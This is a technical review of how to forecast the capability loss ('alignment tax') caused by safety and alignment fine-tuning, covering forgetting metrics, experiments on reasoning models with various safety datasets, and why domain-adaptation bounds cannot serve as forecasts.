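# Predicting Capability Loss from Alignment Fine-Tuning Data Before Training

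## What is being predicted, and what can be measured beforehand

Alignment fine-tuning further trains a language model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or match human preferences. It adjusts the same weights that the model's other abilities depend on, and can unintentionally make the model worse at translation, arithmetic or recalling facts. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the model is trained on safety data.

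Developers usually measure the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities, by testing the model after training and comparing it with the starting model (the model exactly as it stands before the run). A forecast would estimate that loss before the run, from the starting model and the finished dataset. A usable forecast would let a team choose between two datasets, drop the most damaging examples, or decide that the run needs some protection against forgetting. Most of the evidence on such forecasts comes from models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and much of it comes from data unrelated to alignment.

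### The training methods

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts paired with responses and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the combined effect of SFT and later training stages with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, followed by a jumble of dates and fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through all of these stages, outputs his name and two terms of office, then stops.

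The responses in an SFT dataset can come from people, another model, or the starting model. Responses sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and all others are off-policy.

Preference training works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model toward responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the reward on a check of the answer, such as whether a mathematical result is right. The choice of method matters a great deal for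 forecasting, because an SFT dataset contains the text that the model will learn, whereas a PPO dataset contains only prompts, and the model generates the responses during training.

Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix fixed, trains two thin matrices beside it and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

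### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the model assigns the text a high probability.

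KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows when $P$ puts weight where $Q$ puts little. It is not symmetric. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.37, so a reader needs to know which distribution came first to interpret a reported KL value.

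### Capability loss

Capability loss is a difference of scores. Take $K$ benchmarks for abilities that the developers did not mean to change, let $c_k$ be the score on benchmark $k$, and write $\theta_0$ for the starting weights and $\theta_1$ for the weights after the run:

$$\text{capability loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[c_k(\theta_0) - c_k(\theta_1)\bigr].$$

A positive value means the model got worse. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula on benchmarks that don't overlap with the alignment data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the score before minus the score after on a general test suite.

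*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists findings from earlier studies that aligned models have weaker reasoning scores than base models, worse calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), and a narrower range of outputs. A forecast of benchmark scores would miss the last two problems.

### Why averages hide forgetting

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before a training run and 70 after it. It may have kept the same 70, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the answers to each question before and after training. They define forgetting as the share $F$ of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share $G$ that go from wrong to right. The drop in average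 accuracy is only the difference, $F - G$.

On multiple-choice tests some of these flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. A model with accuracy $a$ then gets a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the flips to expect from chance:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}.$$

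They subtract this from $F$ and set negative results to zero. The same amount comes off $G$. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and no question goes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10 points, the correction is 2 and 8 remain. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from its formula.)

The correction probably removes too little. It treats the questions a model gets wrong after training as a random sample, but most are questions it could not answer before training either. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers both before and after training, and guesses the rest anew each time, might score 70%, with 10 points from lucky guesses. Three-quarters of those lucky answers would be wrong on the second attempt, so the model would appear to forget 7.5 points despite having forgotten nothing, and the formula would subtract only 3. Real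 models' guesses vary less than this between attempts. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Harmon and colleagues suspect barely differs from its starting model, shows 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained after the correction, so differences of a point or two in such counts are hard to tell from noise.

Their main comparison covers almost 30 pairs of models. These are the corrected totals for some models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, as percentages of all questions:

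| Kind of training | Model | Forgotten | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | +5.6 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | +1.4 |
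| The same, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | +1.3 |
| The same, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | −24.6 |

Only the first two rows measure the effect of alignment fine-tuning. In the Llama case, the average hardly changes, although roughly one question in nine goes from right to wrong. Losses are also concentrated in certain categories. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost 4.2% and gained 19.0% in mathematics, but lost 15.0% and gained 7.5% in general knowledge. Its worst category was "culture", with 16.5% lost and 5.2% gained, though this category has only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations. Losses from instruction tuning fall somewhat with model size, from 8.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 6.7% for the 32-billion one.

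A model can score lower on a benchmark after training because it has lost knowledge or because it no longer answers in the expected format. Some of the models trained on code wrapped their answers in Python, or gave a number where the test required a letter, and the scoring counted these as errors even though the model may still have known the answer. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting both the loss of knowledge and the change in format.

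### A short history of the alignment tax

The early measurements used models that are now old, but they established the term "alignment tax" for capability lost through alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) examined whether aligned models would be weaker than raw ones. It tested mild interventions, either a long prompt containing fourteen exemplary conversations or fine-tuning that imitates the prompt's effect. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. The prompt slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, at every model size, although changing the test's format moved scores far more. Askell's team warned that more intensive alignment work might still reduce capability.

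In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 using SFT, reward modelling and PPO. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter model. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. The last column is for a variant of PPO that mixes in updates on pretraining text.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
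|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, examples in prompt | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, examples in prompt | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, examples in prompt | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples, it recovered little on DROP, where the final model scored 12 points below GPT-3, compared with 2 points below when examples were included. In trials on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a stronger penalty on KL divergence from the original model did not repair the losses, even at a hundred times the default strength.

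*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the alignment tax throughout RLHF training of OpenLLaMA-3B. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined, so whether it showed a net gain or loss depended on when training stopped. The paper used the instruction-tuned model as its baseline, so its measure of the tax excludes any capabilities already lost during SFT. The comparison with GPT-3 in the table above includes them. Of the remedies tested, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF nearly always gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting.

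Statements from the laboratories in 2026 are more optimistic but offer less evidence on this point. Anthropic had its model Claude search for training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and reports fixes for all ten that did not degrade capabilities. Because the search rejected any method that did degrade them, the result shows that such fixes exist but gives little information about how much capability a model loses when trained on a typical alignment dataset. Anthropic also acknowledges that it checked a limited, predetermined set of capabilities, so the accepted methods may have degraded others.

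In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI devoted 5% of a reinforcement learning run to conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness. The model did better than an equal-compute baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on 3. However, those evaluations test alignment, safety and health advice, so they don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or coding. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data, reports a marginal effect on general capabilities and counts engineering effort, as well as capability loss, as part of the safety tax.

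Some writers think alignment training improves capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, argues that RLHF improved task performance and that competition drove the laboratories to adopt it. Alignment training can improve some of a model's capabilities and reduce others, as the Qwen2.5 figures for mathematics and general knowledge suggest.

### Five levels of information

Forecasts differ in what the forecaster must have in hand. Five levels are worth keeping apart, roughly in order of cost.

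1. The text alone: the number of examples, the length of the responses, the topics, the share of refusals. No model is necessary, and for that reason a forecast at this level is the same for every starting model.
2. Forward passes through the starting model. The model processes the data without learning from them, which yields perplexities and internal activations. The computation is about a third of what one pass of ordinary training takes.
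3. Gradients at the starting weights. These give the direction in which each example would push the weights at the first step.
4. A trial run, meaning a short or complete training run that someone makes only to gather signals for the forecast.
5. Quantities that exist only after training, such as the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the starting model, or the distance the weights moved. They may explain a loss very well, but they forecast nothing.

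A number from the first three levels is a static measure, because it requires no training step.

The gradient level rests on a standard approximation, which Sun and colleagues write out. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the loss on some reference data for an ability worth keeping, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ its gradient. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights,

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_0) + \langle g_{\text{ref}}, \Delta\theta\rangle.$$

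A plain gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{train}}$, so the reference loss changes by about $-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{train}}\rangle$. When the two gradients oppose each other, the inner product is negative and the reference loss rises. An influence estimate is this kind of quantity, computed for one training example and one test item.

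The approximation is good for small steps, but a training run takes many. Sun and colleagues use it to remove the harmful component of each safety update, and they recompute their reference gradients periodically because the local geometry shifts during training. They also name causes of the tax other than gradient interference, including data curation, refusal calibration, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity.

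### How to score a forecast

A team that only wants to choose between datasets needs a forecast that ranks them correctly by capability loss. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of forecast losses matches the order of actual losses. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they have no association, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With few datasets, a forecast can score well by chance. Four datasets have only 24 possible orders, so a random forecast gets the right one about 4% of the time.

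A team with a limit on acceptable loss, such as two points on mathematics, also needs to predict the size of the loss, and the natural score for that is the average error in points. Forecasts can have a high rank correlation and still have a large average error. If the forecasts are 1, 2 and 3 points and the runs lose 5, 10 and 15, the rank correlation is 1 but the average error is 8 points.

Prediction error and rank correlation both need a simple baseline for comparison. If most runs lose about two points, always predicting a two-point loss gives small errors without examining the data. For rankings, the obvious baseline is the number of training examples or steps. A static measure that cannot beat these baselines is not worth computing, even if its correlation is high.

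Forecasters should also test on datasets and models that were not used to build the forecast. Holding out a random share of the questions from the same runs is a much weaker test, because every run is then used both to build the forecast and to test it. The measured capability loss also varies somewhat between repeated runs on the same data, and it depends on the test format. The GPT-3 model trained with PPO and pretraining text lost 12 points on DROP or only 2, depending on whether the prompt contained examples. A forecast error in points can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the spread of repeated measurements under one fixed test format.

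## Safety data that lowers a reasoning model's accuracy

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they can lose much of their accuracy in safety training. The most direct evidence on forecasting the alignment tax comes from experiments on these models, because several teams have fine-tuned the same starting model on different safety datasets and measured how much accuracy it lost with each.

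*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety datasets on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen instruction model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples. Huang's team ran SFT on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs (passes through the data), updating all the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In DirectRefusal, which the team built, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a DeepSeek model reasons about each request for several paragraphs before it answers.

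The tests were AIME24 (30 competition problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
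| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by an average of 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered it by 7.1 points, but it also improved safety much less, and the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful prompts. A forecast of capability loss alone would rank SafeChain first and would not account for this difference in safety.

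### When a related model wrote the data

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DeepSeek had trained the second on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. The model that generated SafeChain was also derived from R1.

| Starting model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after SafeChain |
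|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 42.1 |

Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 1 point and the other two models' by 7 and 8. Huang's team conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. All three models trained on the same text, so its length and format can't explain why their losses differ. The DeepSeek model isn't more resistant to safety training in general, since DirectRefusal lowered its accuracy by 15 points, about as much as LIMO's.

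The three SafeChain losses are only 14, 16 and 2 questions out of 198, though. If a fifth of the answers flip between the original and fine-tuned models, each loss has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the DeepSeek model's advantage is less than two standard errors. Huang's team also did not measure SafeChain's likelihood under any of the three models.

Two later studies allow the same comparison on other models. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on SafeChain using LoRA. They also trained each starting model on its own answers to SafeChain's prompts. When generating answers to harmful prompts, they added an instruction to refuse, and they kept only the answers that a safety classifier accepted. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, repeated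 both kinds of training with full fine-tuning. These are the changes in average reasoning score, in points; the two studies used somewhat different tests.

| Starting model | SafeChain, LoRA | Own answers, LoRA | SafeChain, full | Own answers, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −5.1 | −1.0 | −12.7 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.9 | −0.5 | −5.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
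| R1-Distill-1.5B | −0.2 | +3.5 | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −1.9 |

At the smallest sizes, the DeepSeek model loses less accuracy from training on SafeChain than the Qwen3 models do, as Huang's conjecture predicts. At 8 billion parameters, the order is reversed in both studies, with the DeepSeek model losing about 3.5 points and the Qwen3 model losing none. Whether a related model generated the data is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy loss by itself.

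Reasoning models trained on their own answers are somewhat more accurate than those trained on SafeChain. Accuracy was higher for six of the seven models in Lee's main comparison, by up to 4 points, but for only three of Fu's five models.

Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect an advantage. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the starting model's distribution over responses, $\alpha$ the probability that the safety classifier accepts a response drawn from it, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of its accepted responses. Then any distribution $r$ of accepted responses satisfies

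$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

The first term is the part of the distance that safety training cannot avoid. For a model that already answers safely 40% of the time, it is only 0.92 for the whole response. The second term is zero when the data are the model's own accepted responses, and it grows with each phrasing the model would not have chosen. On this view, most of the distance between safety data and the starting model comes from the wording of the refusals, and very little from the refusal itself. Lee's team add that this distance does not by itself determine the effect on benchmark scores.

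They also had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each write safety data under the same instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. Both got worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point on its own data. This is strong evidence that it matters which model writes the data, but that model's quality may matter as well as its style. R1-Distill-1.5B is the weaker reasoner, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that training on its reasoning traces reduced Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct's general utility by 48% to 57%. Poor quality cannot easily explain R1-Distill-1.5B's own loss, because it trained on data from the stronger model.

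Some of the accuracy loss comes from the training method rather than the text. In Fu's own method, OPSA, the model writes its responses during training, and a frozen copy of the model, given an extra safety instruction, supplies target probabilities for each token. Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with the models' own answers and 0.4 with OPSA. The prompts were essentially the same throughout, so the difference of about 3 points between OPSA and the models' own answers came from the training method, and no measure of the dataset could have predicted it.

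### Rewriting the data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the conjecture by changing the data. They gave the target model each chain of thought and each answer from an existing safety dataset and asked it to restate them in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or mentioned the rewriting task. They then fine-tuned s1.1-7B on the original or the rewritten version, with the same learning rate and number of epochs as Huang's team.

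The three safety datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, have about 1,000 examples each. STAR-1 contains long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that cites safety policies. R1-ACT has a fixed three-step structure, and its 859 harmful examples each end with a stock closing sentence and an empty answer. The average accuracy covers GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 disciplines).

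| Training data | Average, original | Average, rewritten | MATH500, original | MATH500, rewritten | MMLU-Pro, original | MMLU-Pro, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8 | – | 81.4 | – | 28.7 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 10.2 | 65.6 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 20.0 | 59.0 | 4.3 | 18.9 |

Rewriting the data recovered 30 points of accuracy for DirectRefusal and 21 for R1-ACT, with little loss of safety. The models still responded safely to at least 96% of harmful prompts on average. Rewriting recovered only 3.4 points for STAR-1. Even with rewritten data, the model lost 9 to 16 points of accuracy.

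Xie and colleagues ran two further experiments that varied the amount of original DirectRefusal data. In the first, they trained on 100, 300 or 600 original examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6 with 100 examples to 16.4 with 600. The number of examples predicts that decline as well as any measure of distribution would. The second experiment is more informative because it held the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, which increased accuracy from 29.0 to 66.4.

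Both experiments include a run on 600 original examples, which scored 16.4 in one and 29.0 in the other. Nothing in the description of the experiments explains the difference. If it reflects ordinary variation between runs or samples, even a sound forecast for this setup could easily be off by 10 points.

Xie's team conclude that reasoning loss correlates with "distribution shift". They measured this shift in the model's output after training, not in the safety data, so the measure can't be used to forecast the loss. They had the original and fine-tuned models answer the MATH-500 problems, then scored how similar the two sets of answers were in wording (BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L) and meaning (sentence embeddings and BERTScore). The correlation is close to guaranteed, because a model that has stopped solving problems will write answers unlike those of a model that still solves them. The paper reports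 no perplexity or other likelihood for the safety data, original or rewritten.

Rewriting may not have made the data much more likely under the conditions of fine-tuning. The model wrote its version after seeing the original text and an instruction to restate it, but during fine-tuning it has to produce that version from the harmful prompt alone, and s1.1-7B complies with most such prompts.

### What else the rewriting changed

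Rewriting also changed the length and form of the reasoning. In the published STAR-1 example, a rambling first-person deliberation becomes a short summary with labels for the decision and the response plan. In the DirectRefusal example, the stock thought becomes "For safety, I must not answer this question," which is about the same length. If that example is typical, longer reasoning cannot explain the 30-point recovery.

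Variety might explain why rewriting helped some datasets more than others. The original DirectRefusal data contain the same sentence 1,000 times, and the harmful R1-ACT examples share a closing sentence. Rewriting breaks up this repetition, and it helped most on these two datasets. The gain was small for STAR-1, whose reasoning already varied between examples. Xie's team found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock phrases from the data when answering harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Repetition cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy, however, since the original STAR-1 data still lowered accuracy by 17 points.

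Some of the tax that Xie and colleagues measured, and some of the recovery, may reflect whether the model finished within the token limit and in the right format. They allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, while Lee's team allowed 32,768. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought. The most likely reason is that many of s1.1-7B's responses reached the limit before they were complete. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, yet the model scored 4.3 after training on R1-ACT and 7.6 after training on rewritten STAR-1. Scores that low suggest that many responses contained no usable answer. Without MMLU-Pro, rewriting STAR-1 gains 5.7 points instead of 3.4.

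Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, come closest to testing the effect of reasoning length directly. They fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safe responses plus 100 harmless examples. Training on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 changed average accuracy by −2.1 to +0.4 points, while training on short reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4o changed it by −4.4 to +1.8 points. Short reasoning resulted in higher accuracy than long reasoning on two models and lower accuracy on the other two. Changing which model wrote the responses also made little difference. On the 7-billion-parameter model, data from R1, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all left accuracy within 2 points of where it started.

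When the safety data paired an empty chain of thought with a stock refusal, the 7-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy, but Qwen3-14B lost 13 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 19. The losses varied by test. The 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH500 and kept its score on programming problems, while Qwen3-14B dropped from 63.9 to 25.9 on programming and kept its score on MATH500. This looks more like a habit of skipping the reasoning on certain kinds of prompt than a general loss of ability. Lee's team found a similar drop, from 77.2 to 57.8, when they trained Qwen3-4B on refusals it had written itself but with the reasoning removed. Evidently, a model can lose a lot of accuracy even on data it wrote itself if the reasoning is missing.

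The learning rate may matter more than any of the factors above. Zhang and colleagues found that 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance and that reasoning declined markedly at higher rates. Huang's and Xie's teams used a rate ten times as high. Lee's team trained seven models on a version of DirectRefusal, using LoRA and a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and none lost more than 5 points. Reported losses from STAR-1 vary in the same way. In Xie's experiment, training on it lowered s1.1-7B's accuracy by 17 points, but *STAR-1* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports losses of only 1.1% to 3.0% on R1-distilled models.

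### Separating likelihood from length

Of these teams, only Lee's measured the likelihood of the safety data before training. Under Qwen3-1.7B, the model's own answers had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1 had 7.35. The model's reasoning score was 64.9 before training, 64.4 after training on its own answers, and 65.0 after training on STAR-1. Perplexity would have ranked the two datasets wrongly, but neither lowered the score much, so there was little loss to predict. The datasets also differed in size, with 1,000 examples in STAR-1 and tens of thousands of the model's own answers.

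Length also affects perplexity, because perplexity averages over tokens. Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had a safety instruction, and found that their predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens of a response and much less after the 30th. A short refusal consists mostly of those surprising early tokens, while a long refusal also has hundreds of predictable tokens that lower the average. DirectRefusal might therefore have a higher perplexity than SafeChain just because its responses are shorter.

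To separate the effect of length from that of likelihood, an experimenter could collect several refusals to each harmful prompt, some from the starting model and some from other models, and compute the perplexity of each refusal given the prompt alone. They could then build some pairs of datasets that match in length but differ in perplexity, and others that match in perplexity but differ in length, keeping the number of examples and the learning rate fixed. If likelihood drives the loss of accuracy, the high-perplexity datasets should lower accuracy more at every length. The evaluation would need a generous token limit and a count of unfinished answers.

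A simple way to test the effect of repetition separately is to take one sentence that the model produced when it rewrote DirectRefusal and use it as the chain of thought in all 1,000 examples. If average accuracy stays near the 48.7 that Xie's team got with rewritten data, then the wording of the rewrites mattered, but if it falls back toward 18.5, their variety did.

Each comparison would need several runs. Huang's and Xie's teams both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same stated learning rate and number of epochs. Both models scored about 35.4 on GPQA, but on MATH500 Huang's scored 48.8 and Xie's 74.4.

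## Domain adaptation bounds applied to fine-tuning

Huang's conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing is a claim about the distance between distributions. Learning theorists have proved theorems about such distances since the 2000s, in the field of domain adaptation. A typical problem is a spam filter trained on one person's email (the source domain) and used on another's (the target domain). The best-known theorem bounds the error in the target domain using a distance that can be estimated without target labels. A similar bound for fine-tuning would let us forecast capability loss before training.

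### The bound and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers that label every input 0 or 1. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of classifiers available to the learner, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target inputs that a classifier $h$ gets wrong. For every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

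$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term depends on how often pairs of classifiers disagree. Write $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ for the share of source inputs to which $h$ and $h'$ give different labels, and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for the same share in the target. The H∆H-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|\varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h')\bigr|.$$

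It is 0 when every pair disagrees equally often in both domains. It reaches its maximum of 2 when some pair agrees on every input in one domain and disagrees on every input in the other. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest joint error that any single classifier reaches:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\bigr].$$

The proof uses a triangle inequality. If $h$ is wrong about an input, any other classifier either is also wrong about it or disagrees with $h$. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$.

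1. In the target domain, the triangle inequality gives $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, $\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$.
3. In the source domain, the triangle inequality gives $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

Substituting each line into the one before leaves $\varepsilon_S(h)$, half the divergence and the two errors of $h^*$, which add up to $\lambda$.

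One estimates the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate on an even mixture of the two is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 for a classifier at chance and 2 for a perfect one. Strictly, this classifier should come from the set of disagreements between members of $\mathcal{H}$. Finding the best separating classifier is usually intractable, so in practice people use the one that ordinary training produces. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that such approximations give a lower bound on the divergence, so the theorem's bound is no longer guaranteed to hold once the estimate replaces the true value.

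### A worked example

In fine-tuning, the alignment data are the source, the old tasks are the target, and $h$ is the fine-tuned model. The theorem covers only binary classification, so applying it literally requires a yes-or-no question, such as whether to refuse a prompt.

Suppose the fine-tuned model has an error of 0.05 on the alignment data, the best possible model has a joint error of 0.02, and a classifier distinguishes alignment prompts from old-task prompts with 5% error, which gives a divergence of 1.8. Adding half the divergence to the two model errors gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.97. The bound therefore guarantees only that the old-task error is at most 97%, while random guessing on a binary task would give 50%.

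The bound falls below 0.5 only if the divergence is under 0.86, which means that even the best separating classifier gets more than 28% of the prompts wrong. A useful guarantee requires a much smaller divergence. If the model started with a target error of 0.10 and the developers could accept a loss of two points, the divergence could be at most 0.10, and the best separating classifier would have to get at least 47.5% of the prompts wrong.

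Safety data are far from that. Harmful requests and mathematics problems differ in vocabulary, form and subject, so a simple classifier should separate them almost perfectly. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations probably would too. According to *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), large-scale pretraining typically gives varied language tasks nearly orthogonal representations.

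### Why the bound cannot serve as a forecast

Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains one model that refuses every prompt and another that refuses only harmful ones. Both have zero error on a safety dataset of only harmful prompts. They agree on all of those prompts and disagree on every mathematics problem, so the divergence is 2. The second model is right on both, so $\lambda$ is 0. The theorem therefore gives both models the same upper bound on target error, 0 + 2/2 + 0 = 1. The first model's target error is in fact 1, but the second model's is 0 because it has lost no capability.

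The problem is that the theorem holds for every classifier in the class, including those that no sensible training run would produce. A real run starts with a model that can already solve the mathematics problems, and it often leaves most of that ability intact. The bound does not include the starting weights, the learning rate or the number of steps, although reported capability losses from the same safety dataset vary widely between training setups.

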